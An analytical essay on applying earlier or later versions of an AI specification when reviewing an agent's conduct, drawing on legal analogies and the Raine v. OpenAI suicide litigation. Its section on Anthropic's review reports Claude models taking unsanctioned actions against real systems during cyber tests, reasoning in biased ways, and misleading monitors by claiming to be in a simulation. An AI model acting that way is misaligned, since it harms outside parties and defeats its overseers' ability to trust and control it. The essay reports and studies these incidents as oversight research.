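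Article 27 treats procedural rules differently, and panels apply the current ones even to old violations. These include the time limit for bringing a case and the period within which a second violation counts as a repeat. New Zealand's 2025 rules exempt both provisions by number from the general ban on retroactive application. A likely justification is that athletes rely on the list of banned substances when deciding what to take, but have no similar reason to rely on the details of a future hearing. Laboratories also re-test stored samples with methods that did not exist when the athlete competed. If a better test reveals a substance that was already banned, the athlete can't reasonably complain that it used to be undetectable.

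Under the same division, a reviewer would judge an agent's conduct by the old rule but use today's methods to evaluate it. The reviewer would ask whether the deletion of 10 June was consistent with version B's preference for reversible actions, but could use a log-analysis tool released in July to find out whether the agent had noticed cheaper storage. The reviewer could also run the same model snapshot a hundred times in a copy of the original environment to see whether the deletion was typical.

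The division is harder to maintain when the method is a model that grades the action. If the developer tuned the grader on examples for version C, the grader might mark down any deletion without confirmation, even with version B in its prompt. Rhodes and Singer's tests showed that a new grader can change the results as much as a new rule can. To guard against this, a reviewer could first run the new grader on some June actions that people had already judged under version B and check that its verdicts are similar.

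Changes in how much proof a reviewer needs are also difficult to classify. The World Anti-Doping Agency's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) lists the violations in Article 2 and puts the burdens, standards and methods of proof in Article 3, which makes proof look like procedure. But Chase included laws that let a court convict on less evidence among the retroactive laws that the US Constitution forbids. Suppose version C required agents to record their reasons before deleting anything, and allowed reviewers to treat a missing record as proof of carelessness. Nobody had told the business to keep such records in June, so applying that provision to the deletion would punish it for not following a later rule. A reviewer should adopt new methods that reveal more about what happened, but not new presumptions that replace evidence nobody was required to keep.

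Under New Zealand's 2027 rules, violations from before the effective date also count as first or second violations when a panel sets the penalty for a later violation. By analogy, a finding that the agent chose badly on 10 June under version B could justify a more severe response to a September deletion under version C. Counting earlier violations works well for athletes because an athlete remains the same person. But the developer might retrain the model after June or replace it under the same product name, and the June finding would then be weak evidence about the new snapshot. The finding would still be relevant to the business if the business had left the same permissions in place.

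### Meta's Oversight Board

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced changes to its policies and their enforcement, including the rules on hateful conduct. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, later published eleven decisions together. The Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* describes them as the first to reflect on those changes.

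One of them concerned two videos about transgender people that Meta had left online. According to the NZ Herald, the Board found that the posts broke neither the old nor the new rules on hate speech, because they did not directly attack people for their gender identity. A minority thought the posts would have broken the old rules. The Board upheld Meta's decisions in both cases.

The majority avoided a dispute over which version governed by testing the posts under both. This is a useful first step for any reviewer, because many revisions won't affect the case at hand. In the deletion case, it would show that the choice matters, since the reviewer would criticize the action under version B but find a violation under version C. The Board's members also reached different conclusions from the same old text, so reviewers may still disagree about the verdict after they settle which version applies.

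A content board has another reason to look at both versions. When a post is still online, the board can ask whether the company was right to leave it up and whether it should stay up now. The current rules are the natural standard for the second question. A deletion is over once the files are gone, but some agent actions have continuing effects. If an agent published a web page on 10 June or gave a contractor access to a database, a reviewer could judge the original decision under version B and use version C to decide whether to take down the page or withdraw the access.

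The Board also comments on the rules themselves. In the case about the two videos, it objected to Meta's use of "transgenderism" in the revised policy. In its *Multiple Case Decision* on two anti-immigrant posts, another of the eleven decisions, it overturned Meta on both posts and recommended that the company identify how the January changes might harm people's rights. A reviewer of an agent could likewise conclude that the agent complied with version B and that version B was too weak. Keeping the two findings separate reduces the temptation to stretch an old rule to condemn a bad outcome.

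### The US Federal Trade Commission

The cases so far concern people who have to follow the rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, deals with companies that change their promises to others. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. The company had collected customers' data under one privacy policy, then changed the policy so that it could share the data with third parties. The FTC alleged that the company broke the law by doing this without notifying customers or getting their consent. In 2023 the agency made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company.

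In February 2024, FTC staff applied the same reasoning to AI companies, which have a strong incentive to train on their customers' data. The staff warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to give itself permission to do this and disclose the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, interprets the agency's position as requiring affirmative consent for any material retroactive change to a privacy policy. This is firmer than the staff's "may", but the difference is unlikely to help a company that changed its terms in secret.

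The FTC looks to the version in force when the customer handed over the data. An agent may act on that data later, under a different version. Suppose a client gives a business its archive on 3 June under version B, under which agents should prefer reversible actions. The developer publishes version C on 1 July, under which agents may delete freely, and the agent deletes the archive on 10 July. Version C, in force at the time of the deletion, permits it. But the client handed over its files under version B, and nobody asked whether it accepted the change. The FTC's reasoning supports holding the companies to version B for files they received in June, or at least requiring them to warn the client and give it a chance to take the files back.

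The argument depends on whether version B was a promise. A privacy policy tells customers what a company will do with their data, whereas OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target that its models may not yet meet. A client would have a better case if the business had quoted version B in its contract or sales material, because the business itself would then have made the promise. The FTC's approach prevents a company from quietly withdrawing protection it has promised, but it gives no reason to treat a stricter version C as though the client had been promised it in June.

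### Where the comparison with a developer fails

Sentencing, anti-doping and consumer protection rules all give some protection to people who did not write them and could not know how they would change. The defendant and the athlete avoid a harsher later rule, and the customer keeps an earlier promise. The Oversight Board's case fits this pattern less well because the majority reached the same result under both texts. On blame for the deletion of 10 June, the sentencing and anti-doping approaches lead to version B. None of the four approaches gives any weight to the version a model was trained on.

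Neither the business nor the client wrote the specification, and they want opposite verdicts, so a principle of protecting whoever had no control over the text can't be used to decide between them. The sentencing and anti-doping rules avoid this problem because they cover the offender's penalty and leave most of the victim's claims to other law.

The analogy is weakest when the developer reviews its own model. Judges apply the Sentencing Commission's manual, and panels hear cases under WADA's Code. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule Meta, and companies that rewrite their privacy policies answer to the FTC. A developer that investigates its own agent may write version C, decide whether it clarifies version B, choose which of the two applies, and judge the agent's action. It also decides when revisions take effect, whereas sentencing amendments normally take effect in November and athletes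 learn of a new Code long before it applies.

Applying whichever version is more lenient would be especially risky when the developer who benefits also writes the specification, because it can relax the text after an incident and then rely on the change. The defendant in Peugh v. United States could not lower the sentencing range for fraud before his hearing, and an athlete cannot remove a drug from the banned list.

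## Can a clarification written after an incident be applied to it?

The developer in the deletion case might try to avoid choosing between versions B and C by announcing that C only clarifies B. It could argue that an agent that prefers reversible actions would obviously ask before deleting a client's files. On that view, version B already required confirmation, the agent broke that requirement on 10 June, and nobody is judging the deletion by a later rule.

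This argument has some merit, because nobody can write a rule that settles every situation in advance, and somebody has to decide the remaining cases. Courts normally apply a new interpretation to the dispute in which they announce it, although neither side could have read it beforehand. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a written constitution, which needs "interpretive machinery, clarifications, and explicit rulings" for unforeseen cases. A reviewer who ignored every later explanation would sometimes apply a misreading that the developer had since corrected. American judges using an old sentencing manual consider later clarifying amendments for much the same reason.

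The objection is that a rule-maker can call any change a clarification, and may gain by doing so. When OpenAI added a section of principles for users under 18 in December 2025, it wrote that the update "clarifies how those rules are intended to apply in teen conversations". OpenAI also revises the Spec when it finds ambiguities where "different reasonable interpretations lead to different behavior". When it removes such an ambiguity, it rejects a reading it considered reasonable, which changes the rule for anyone who had relied on that reading.

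Both sides can accept that a true clarification applies to earlier acts. They disagree about how a reviewer can tell what version B meant on 10 June without taking the developer's word for it.

### Legal limits on new readings

On 14 March 1960, two Black college students sat down in the whites-only restaurant section of a drugstore in Columbia, South Carolina. An employee then put up a chain with a "no trespassing" sign. The students refused to leave, and the state convicted them under a law against entering someone's land after notice not to enter. They had received no notice before entering, but South Carolina's highest court upheld the convictions by reading the law to cover people who stay after the owner tells them to leave.

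The students won in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bouie v. City of Columbia* (1964). Justice Brennan wrote for the Court that when judges unforeseeably enlarge a criminal law and apply it to past conduct, their ruling has the same effect as an ex post facto law. Judges may not apply a new reading to past conduct if it is "unexpected and indefensible" in light of the law as it stood before the act. He thought a surprise reading of a precise rule was worse than a vague rule, because people who read the precise rule have no reason to ask whether it might cover them, as they would with a vague one.

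Brennan also gave reasons beyond the wording. South Carolina's courts had required notice before entry for 95 years. The arresting officer told the students that they were committing a breach of the peace and did not mention trespass. Two months after the sit-in, the state legislature made it a crime to refuse to leave, which suggested that legislators did not think the old law covered it. Version C could count against the developer in the same way, because a developer that believed version B already required confirmation had less reason to write version C. The inference is weak, however, since rule-makers also restate rules that people keep misunderstanding.

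Brennan also quoted the legal scholar Paul Freund, who distinguished two problems with a vague rule. Such a rule gives too little guidance to the people it regulates and too little to those who judge them. A later ruling can help the judges immediately, but it can guide the people regulated only in what they do afterward. Version C likewise helps the reviewer but came too late to guide the business.

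The Supreme Court limited this protection in Rogers v. Tennessee (2001). Rogers stabbed a man who died about 15 months later. Under an old common-law rule, a killing was murder only if the victim died within a year and a day, but Tennessee's highest court abolished the rule and upheld Rogers's conviction. The Supreme Court allowed this by five votes to four, holding that the abolition was not unexpected and indefensible. The rule dated from a time when doctors could not reliably trace a death to an old injury, most states that had reconsidered it had dropped it, and it had never decided the outcome of a reported Tennessee murder case. The dissenters objected that the Tennessee court had done to Rogers what the legislature could not have done.

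After Rogers, a reviewer might ask whether the business could have foreseen the confirmation rule. If, in June, every other major developer already required confirmation before deletion, the business would have had some warning. Brennan, however, thought that one state's reading of its own law would rarely give fair warning of what another state's law means. Similarly, a business that chose one developer's agent had little reason to study other developers' specifications.

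Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham (2012) is a closer analogy, because it was a civil dispute about a body interpreting rules it had written itself. Federal law exempts "outside salesmen" from overtime pay. Drug companies had for decades treated the representatives who visit doctors as exempt, and the Department of Labor had not acted against them. In 2009 the department began arguing in court briefs that the representatives were not exempt. Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own regulations, but the Supreme Court refused. It said deference would cause unfair surprise by imposing potentially massive liability for conduct from long before the department announced its reading. The Court then interpreted the law for itself and ruled for the company, again by five to four.

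In Christopher, the court denied the department's reading its special weight but could still have adopted that reading if the text had supported it. A reviewer could treat a developer's clarification the same way, as an argument about what version B meant.

### A test for later clarifications

Based on these decisions, a reviewer could check whether the old wording supports the clarified reading, whether the developer was already using that reading, and whether independent readers of the old text reach it before applying the clarification to an earlier act. This test is a proposal and does not come from any court or developer.

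Version C fails the check on wording for much the same reason that it counts as substantive under the sentencing criteria. Version B's preference for reversible actions is a different duty from version C's requirement to ask first, just as remaining was a different act from entering in Bouie's case. An agent that deletes a fully backed-up file without asking follows version B but violates version C.

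To check earlier use, the reviewer would look at the developer's training and evaluation records. A developer that tests its models has to decide which answers pass, and those decisions show how it reads its own rules. OpenAI uses its Model Spec evaluations partly to check whether models interpret the Spec as OpenAI intended. Suppose the developer had a test in May in which an agent deleted a folder without asking. If the grading instructions marked this as a failure, the developer already held its reading before the loss. A pass would contradict the claim that version B always required confirmation. The reviewer could prove the date of a grading instruction with the same methods used to prove the old text of a specification.

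An earlier reading helps give notice only if people could find it. The Supreme Court upheld a conviction under a vaguely worded Tennessee law partly because the state's courts had already rejected a narrow reading of it in public decisions. Grading instructions, however, are often private. They could be evidence that the developer acted in good faith, and they would help the developer find out why training failed. But the business could not have consulted them, so their earlier use isn't enough to justify blaming it.

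For the check on independent readers, the reviewer gives people or models version B and the record of what the agent knew, and asks what version B required it to do. The question should be open, because a reader who sees the proposed answer may find it more natural than it is. OpenAI has a similar aim when it drafts the Spec: one reader should be able to write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the lines. With invented figures, the results for three later clarifications might be:

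| Later clarification of version B | Readers who reach it from version B alone |
|---|---|
| The agent must get confirmation before any deletion | 2 of 20 |
| A deletion is irreversible if only the storage provider can restore the file | 11 of 20 |
| Wiping a disk that holds the only copy is irreversible | 20 of 20 |

The reviewer can apply the clarification about wiping a disk to an earlier act but should treat the confirmation rule as new. The clarification about the storage provider is harder because version B was ambiguous. As a last resort, courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it. A reviewer could do the same and refuse to let the developer choose, after the loss, the reading that shifts the blame to its customer. If the client made a claim against the developer, the same rule would favour the reading that is worse for the developer.

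Failing the test does not clear the agent. The reviewer can still find that it chose badly under version B as written.

### How often readers disagree

The check on independent readers depends on how much readers disagree in general. On difficult cases, AI judges disagree often. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two legitimate values. They then had three models judge 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Each judge received the complete Spec, the request and the answer, and reasoned about possible violations before deciding. Counting an answer as flagged if the judge called it non-compliant or ambiguous, the results were:

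| Judge | Answers flagged | Agreement with o3 | Agreement with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.1% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| OpenAI o3 | 35.5% | | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 76.8% | |

Two judges that each flagged about 40% of answers at random would still agree on about 52% of them (0.4² + 0.6²). The three pairs of judges agreed 72% of the time on average, which is 20 of the 48 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. That ratio is the Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues report, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. With three judges and two possible verdicts, an average of 72% also means that all three agreed on about 58% of the answers and one dissented on the other 42%.

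Most of the disagreements came from different readings of the Spec, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained no false statements. Claude 4 Sonnet judged it a violation because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. The Spec's accuracy requirement does not clearly cover omissions. Zhang and colleagues also found that no judge was consistently strict or lenient, so a reviewer can't correct a judge's verdicts by adjusting them all in one direction.

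The requests were meant to be difficult, and judges would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. But incidents that reach a review are often difficult too. The test also used written answers instead of agents' actions, so the percentages may not apply to actions such as deleting files.

Short, general rules produce even more disagreement. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five openly available models judged 1,000 real conversations against 56 one-sentence rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that answers must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85% of them. One dissenter in five is a low bar for disagreement, and a careful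 reviewer would not choose that rule to settle a dispute over money. Version B's preference for reversible actions is more concrete, but it also leaves much to judgement.

He et al. then told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 methods adapted from how courts read statutes. One method is to read a rule narrowly, by its words, and another is to read it broadly, by its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, models with no prescribed method disagreed the most or nearly the most. Reviewers should therefore choose a method of interpretation before asking anyone to read version B.

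When not told how to interpret the text, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. In the deletion case, a broad reader is more likely to infer a duty to ask for confirmation from a preference for reversible actions. A reviewer could ask half the readers to interpret version B narrowly and half broadly. If only the broad readers found the confirmation rule, the developer's clarification would depend on a choice of method that nobody had announced in June.

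### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Knowing that the client lost its archive may also lead readers to judge the deletion more harshly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this kind of hindsight bias in 1975. He gave people accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces, and asked how likely each possible ending had been. People he had told a particular ending rated it more likely than did people who had not been told an ending. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

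Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect on legal blame. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. Hiring an operator for the winter would cost $100,000 a year and prevent floods that would each cause $1 million of damage, so it was worthwhile if the annual chance of a flood exceeded 10%. Some students heard a planning hearing, held before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. Others heard a trial with almost the same evidence, held after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

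At the planning hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one, even though they were instructed to judge by the information available when the city made its decision.

The judge also warned about half of the trial group that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked these students to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made no measurable difference. Among students who heard it, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that such warnings may work only if people have to write down the alternatives, as they did in earlier experiments that reduced the bias.

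The groups were small, and by a standard approximation the true gap between hearing and trial could be anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. The students also decided alone, without discussing the case as a jury would, and a trial may lead people to look for somebody to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that these features could explain part of the gap. They studied how people estimate risk, not how they interpret rules, but applying version B to the deletion involves both, because how strongly the agent should have preferred a reversible action depends on how dangerous the deletion looked.

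### Reviewing without the outcome

Since warnings don't seem to work, it is better to hide the outcome from the people who interpret the rule. They would receive version B, the agent's runtime instructions and the log up to 14:32:07 on 10 June, but not version C, the client's complaint or anything else from after the deletion.

Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a similar proposal for trials, in which one jury would decide whether the defendant was careless without learning of the harm. They doubt this would be practical, because jurors would guess that an accident had happened. A reviewer of AI agents can hide the harm more easily by mixing the record of 10 June with, say, 19 other deletions from the same logs, most of which harmed nobody. The readers would assess all 20 without knowing which one had led to the review.

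Such a review is easy to run with models, because each copy starts without any memory of the case. The reviewer should choose models whose training ended before the incident, since a later model's training data may include accounts of it. The models should also come from several developers, in case the developer under review has tuned its own models on version C.

The agent's own account may mislead even a reader who doesn't know the outcome. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed one serious incident because they believed the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. Readers in the deletion case should judge what the agent did and what information it had before they read its explanation.

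Hiding the outcome also removes some evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be evidence of how likely it was beforehand, and criticises courts for handling such evidence inconsistently. Suppose a reviewer thinks deletions of this kind destroy something valuable either 5% or 20% of the time, and considers both figures equally plausible. After a loss, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises from 50% to 80% (0.20 ÷ 0.25). The loss is therefore evidence that the deletion was dangerous, but it doesn't establish that the agent or the business could have known this on 10 June, which is what matters for blame. A two-stage review could use both kinds of evidence. Readers would first record their verdict without knowing the outcome, then learn the outcome and explain any change.

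### How Anthropic judged Claude's conduct

During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 runs and calls them "unsanctioned", meaning that they went beyond the intended scope of the evaluation. Anthropic therefore used the purpose of the test as its standard for judging the actions. It also called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

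Others judged the same conduct by different standards. AISI (2026) asked whether the model had acted as intended, including whether it had respected the limits it had been given. Semafor, a news outlet, compared the conduct with the line in Claude's constitution that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". Semafor's standard has the advantage of having been public before the test. But the constitution does not cover every Claude model, and the comparison holds only if the constitution applied to Mythos 5 in a test with the model's cyber safeguards switched off.

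An intended scope is harder to check, because people can intend limits they never write down. This problem arose in four other incidents, which Anthropic assessed in September 2026. Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that an outside partner built, and none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

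Anthropic judged the models by two general faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify what the model is doing) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when this could cause harm). It did not claim that the prompts had always contained a limit, and its summary does not cite the constitution or any dated rule. But Anthropic had already reported milder examples of both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its models. In one example, Claude Fable 5 had rationalised fixing prices in a simulated business after earlier describing the practice as unethical. Anthropic's standard would therefore pass the check on earlier use, and outsiders could have known about it because the reports were public.

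Anthropic also used a form of blind reading, in which it showed individual tool outputs from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. This supports the finding of biased reasoning, since the same model could interpret the evidence correctly when it wasn't in the middle of the task.

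Anthropic's September verdict was harsher than its first. On 30 July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude's reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Anthropic later decided that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It reached the new verdict by re-examining the facts and did not announce a new reading of a rule. A reviewer who changes a verdict should record whether the reason was new evidence about the facts or a new reading of a rule, because better evidence about 10 June can properly count against the agent even when a later rule cannot.

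### Later fixes as proof of earlier fault

The client's lawyer might concede that version C was a new rule and still use it as evidence. The lawyer could argue that the developer must have known its earlier guidance was careless, because it introduced a confirmation rule three weeks after the loss. American courts often exclude evidence offered for this purpose. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of a later safety measure when a party offers it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning.

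One reason is that a later repair is weak evidence of earlier fault. People make repairs after pure accidents too, and learning something from an accident doesn't mean they were careless before it. The other reason is to encourage repairs. If every improvement counted as an admission of fault, a company facing a lawsuit might leave the hazard in place. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic strengthened its monitoring and set new requirements for outside testers after the 2026 incidents. Anthropic later wrote that some of its measures went further than the incidents might strictly demand. A company would be less willing to do that if each extra precaution were treated as proof that the old ones had been negligent.

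Rule 407 has exceptions. If the developer denied that it could have built a confirmation step by June, the client could use version C to show that building one was feasible. Most federal courts apply the rule only to measures taken by the party being sued, so version C might be admissible in a claim against the business, which didn't write it. Many courts also admit the findings of an investigation after an accident, even when they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. Anthropic's statement that the four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated from the internet is closer to a finding than to a repair.

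California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct". In Ault v. International Harvester (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this does not cover strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Ault was hurt when his vehicle left the road, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer had since switched to a stronger iron, and the court let the jury hear about the change. It reasoned that a mass producer would not keep selling a dangerous product just to avoid creating evidence, because more injuries and lawsuits would follow. Federal Rule 407 has explicitly excluded evidence of later measures in product-defect cases since 1997, so the result can depend on which court hears the claim. This could matter to AI developers, because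 the plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI, a California case, pleaded strict liability as well as negligence.

The reasoning in Ault fits a change to the model better than a change to its specification. A manufacturer has to alter the gearbox to stop the injuries, and anyone can find the alteration. An AI developer, however, can train its next model to ask before deleting files without changing the published specification. If courts treated version C as evidence of a defect, the developer would still have good reason to fix the agent, but less reason to publish the rule.

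## Is an action excused if it complied with a rule that had been loosened?

A developer can also loosen a rule before an incident. Suppose the developer in the deletion case had required confirmation before every deletion until May, then dropped the requirement a week before launching the storage agent. On 10 June the agent deletes the client's files without asking, which complies with the version in force that day. Applying that version is not retroactive, and the business could have read it beforehand, so the usual objections to applying later rules don't help the client.

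The closest real dispute is Raine v. OpenAI. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their law firm, Edelson PC, filed a *First Amended Complaint* on 22 October 2025, alleging that OpenAI twice weakened its guidance on self-harm before Adam died. ChatGPT was working as a chatbot, not as an agent with tools, but the same question arises about which version of the guidance applies.

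### The parents' account and the published texts

The conversations ran from September 2024 to April 2025. The parents compare them with three texts:

| Text | The parents' account | Published wording |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm | Refuse requests for content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm |
| Model Spec of 8 May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule and told ChatGPT to stay in the conversation | A ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, and a separate default against quitting the conversation |
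| Revision of 12 February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked only for care | The same ban under its own heading, and a longer default on supportive conversation |

The complaint reproduces the 2022 guideline, which is narrower than the parents' description of it. A person who writes that they feel suicidal isn't requesting content that promotes self-harm, so the guideline did not clearly require ChatGPT to refuse to talk to them. It more plausibly covered a request for instructions. The parents also describe the refusals as programmed "hard stops", but OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* explains that the company wrote its guidelines for the people who rated the model's answers during training. The date doesn't reliably identify the version either, because OpenAI updated the July 2022 guidelines that December, according to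 Fortune (2023).

In OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first version, users and developers can override the guidance on staying in the conversation, which is a default, but not the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. An assistant can follow both by declining to help with self-harm and continuing to talk, although the parents call the combination an unresolvable contradiction. OpenAI's example shows the assistant declining such a request and then turning to the user's difficulties. Elsewhere in the complaint, Edelson PC writes that the Spec "commanded ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests". That is compatible with the claim that OpenAI had abolished a refusal rule only if the 2022 rule covered all discussion of self-harm, which its wording does not establish.

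The parents are right that the February 2025 section on disallowed content omits self-harm, which appears instead in a section on taking extra care in risky situations. The complaint includes the opening of that section, where the assistant is instructed to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm". Further down, OpenAI has a separate rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". That rule kept its May 2024 wording and had Platform authority, then the highest level. Edelson PC acknowledges the rule but alleges that OpenAI knew the safeguard was ineffective.

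In February 2025 OpenAI made the general rule on hazardous information stricter. The May 2024 version covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the new one also covered detailed steps for any other activity that could harm people. OpenAI also changed the statement that the assistant "should not" change or quit a conversation about mental health to say that it should "never" do so. A reviewer could reasonably see this as a loosening, because it gave the model more reason to continue a conversation that a person ought to take over.

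OpenAI published another version of its specification on the day Adam Raine died, but the complaint does not mention it. That version's passages on self-harm and mental health are the same as those in the February version, so it does not matter which of the two was in force during his last conversation, early that morning.

### Whether the model broke the action-time version

The complaint combines three questions that need different evidence: whether ChatGPT broke the version in force, whether any revision had reached the model, and whether OpenAI was at fault for making that revision.

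On the first, the parents allege that ChatGPT helped their son prepare for suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. If the transcripts confirm this, the replies broke the ban in both the May 2024 and February 2025 texts. OpenAI could not then excuse the replies by citing looser guidance, because it had kept the ban throughout.

The parents, however, argue that the replies followed the February guidance step by step, by acknowledging his feelings, reassuring him and keeping him talking. This would support Edelson PC's claim that the death was "not a glitch", because a model that followed its instructions suggests a decision by the company rather than a malfunction. But a reply can follow those steps and still violate the Spec. OpenAI gave the guidance on supportive conversation only User authority, so the ban prevails wherever the two conflict. Under the same guidance,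 the assistant was also supposed to avoid "normalizing harmful behavior".

OpenAI disputes how the parents describe the conversations. It wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint included "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and relied partly on its terms of use. A customer's breach of those terms might affect what OpenAI owes, but it doesn't determine whether the model followed the Spec.

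A San Francisco judge combined the case with a dozen others at the end of January 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, describes OpenAI's legal responsibility as still an open question.

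### Whether the revision had reached the model

A change to the Spec can explain ChatGPT's replies only if OpenAI had trained or instructed the model to follow it. The parents treat each publication date as the date OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. But according to The Verge's *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*, the February 2025 release did not "immediately change" how ChatGPT or OpenAI's other products behaved. The Verge had reported much the same about the first Spec in May 2024.

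In the first Spec, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet used the document in its current form, although parts of it came from documentation already used in training. GPT-4o, the model in the case, launched five days later, so OpenAI can't have trained that first release on the Spec as published. It may have trained it on older internal guidance with similar content. Any loosening could have reached users before May 2024, when no outsider could see it, or some time afterwards.

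The February revision could have reached the model in a later update. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in January and late March 2025, the second time six weeks after the revision. OpenAI has not publicly linked either update to a version of the Spec.

The parents cite their son's use as evidence, alleging that it rose from a few dozen exchanges a day in January to more than 300 by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. The timing fits their theory, but his use might have grown under either text because he was becoming more unwell or more attached to the product. A better test would compare many users' conversations before and after each update, or put the same conversations to the GPT-4o snapshots from before and after February. OpenAI has the records for this, and a court can order it to produce them.

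Training may instead have failed to make the model follow a rule that was still in place. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published on the day the parents first sued, states that the company trains ChatGPT not to comply when people write that they want to hurt themselves, and to steer them towards help. The complaint quotes OpenAI conceding that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Edelson PC also cites OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single prompts and 73.5% in longer dialogues.

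The parents call this explanation a distraction and allege that ChatGPT sometimes gave no warning even in a first exchange. If OpenAI is right, the February revision did not cause the replies, but the company would still have to explain why it released a model for long conversations after testing it, as the parents allege, almost entirely on single prompts.

### Whether OpenAI was at fault for the revision

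Fault depends on why OpenAI changed the guidance, what it knew about the risks and what else it could have done. The parents allege that it wanted people to use ChatGPT more, and that it squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before a Google event. They also allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024. They make that last claim "on information and belief", which means they believe it but don't know it first-hand.

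OpenAI gave different reasons for the February changes. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes them to outside feedback and continued research, and presents them as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. It explains the revision as a whole and doesn't mention self-harm, the subject of the passages at issue in the case.

There is a serious argument for moving away from a flat refusal, because someone in distress who receives only "I can't answer that" may feel rejected and stop looking for help. The clinicians whose open letter the parents cite also wanted ChatGPT to do more than refuse. It should say at once that it is not human and cannot provide the support the person needs, and direct them to somebody they trust or to a crisis line. Under that advice, the model would refer the person to other people much sooner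 than under OpenAI's guidance. A court assessing the revision would need expert evidence on the choice between these approaches, and on what OpenAI knew about long conversations when it chose.

### Why compliance doesn't settle the matter

If a reviewer considers only the version in force when the agent acted, a developer can loosen a rule just before a launch and call whatever follows compliant. Protections against retroactive rules don't prevent this, because the change comes before the act. Applying the stricter old version wouldn't solve the problem, since it would hold the agent, and perhaps the business, to a rule the developer had openly withdrawn.

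The reviewer can instead reach two verdicts, one on the agent and one on the developer. In the altered deletion case, the agent complied with the version in force on 10 June. Whether the developer acted carelessly when it dropped the confirmation rule in May is a separate question. The reviewer must judge that by a standard from outside the specification, because the specification itself is under review.

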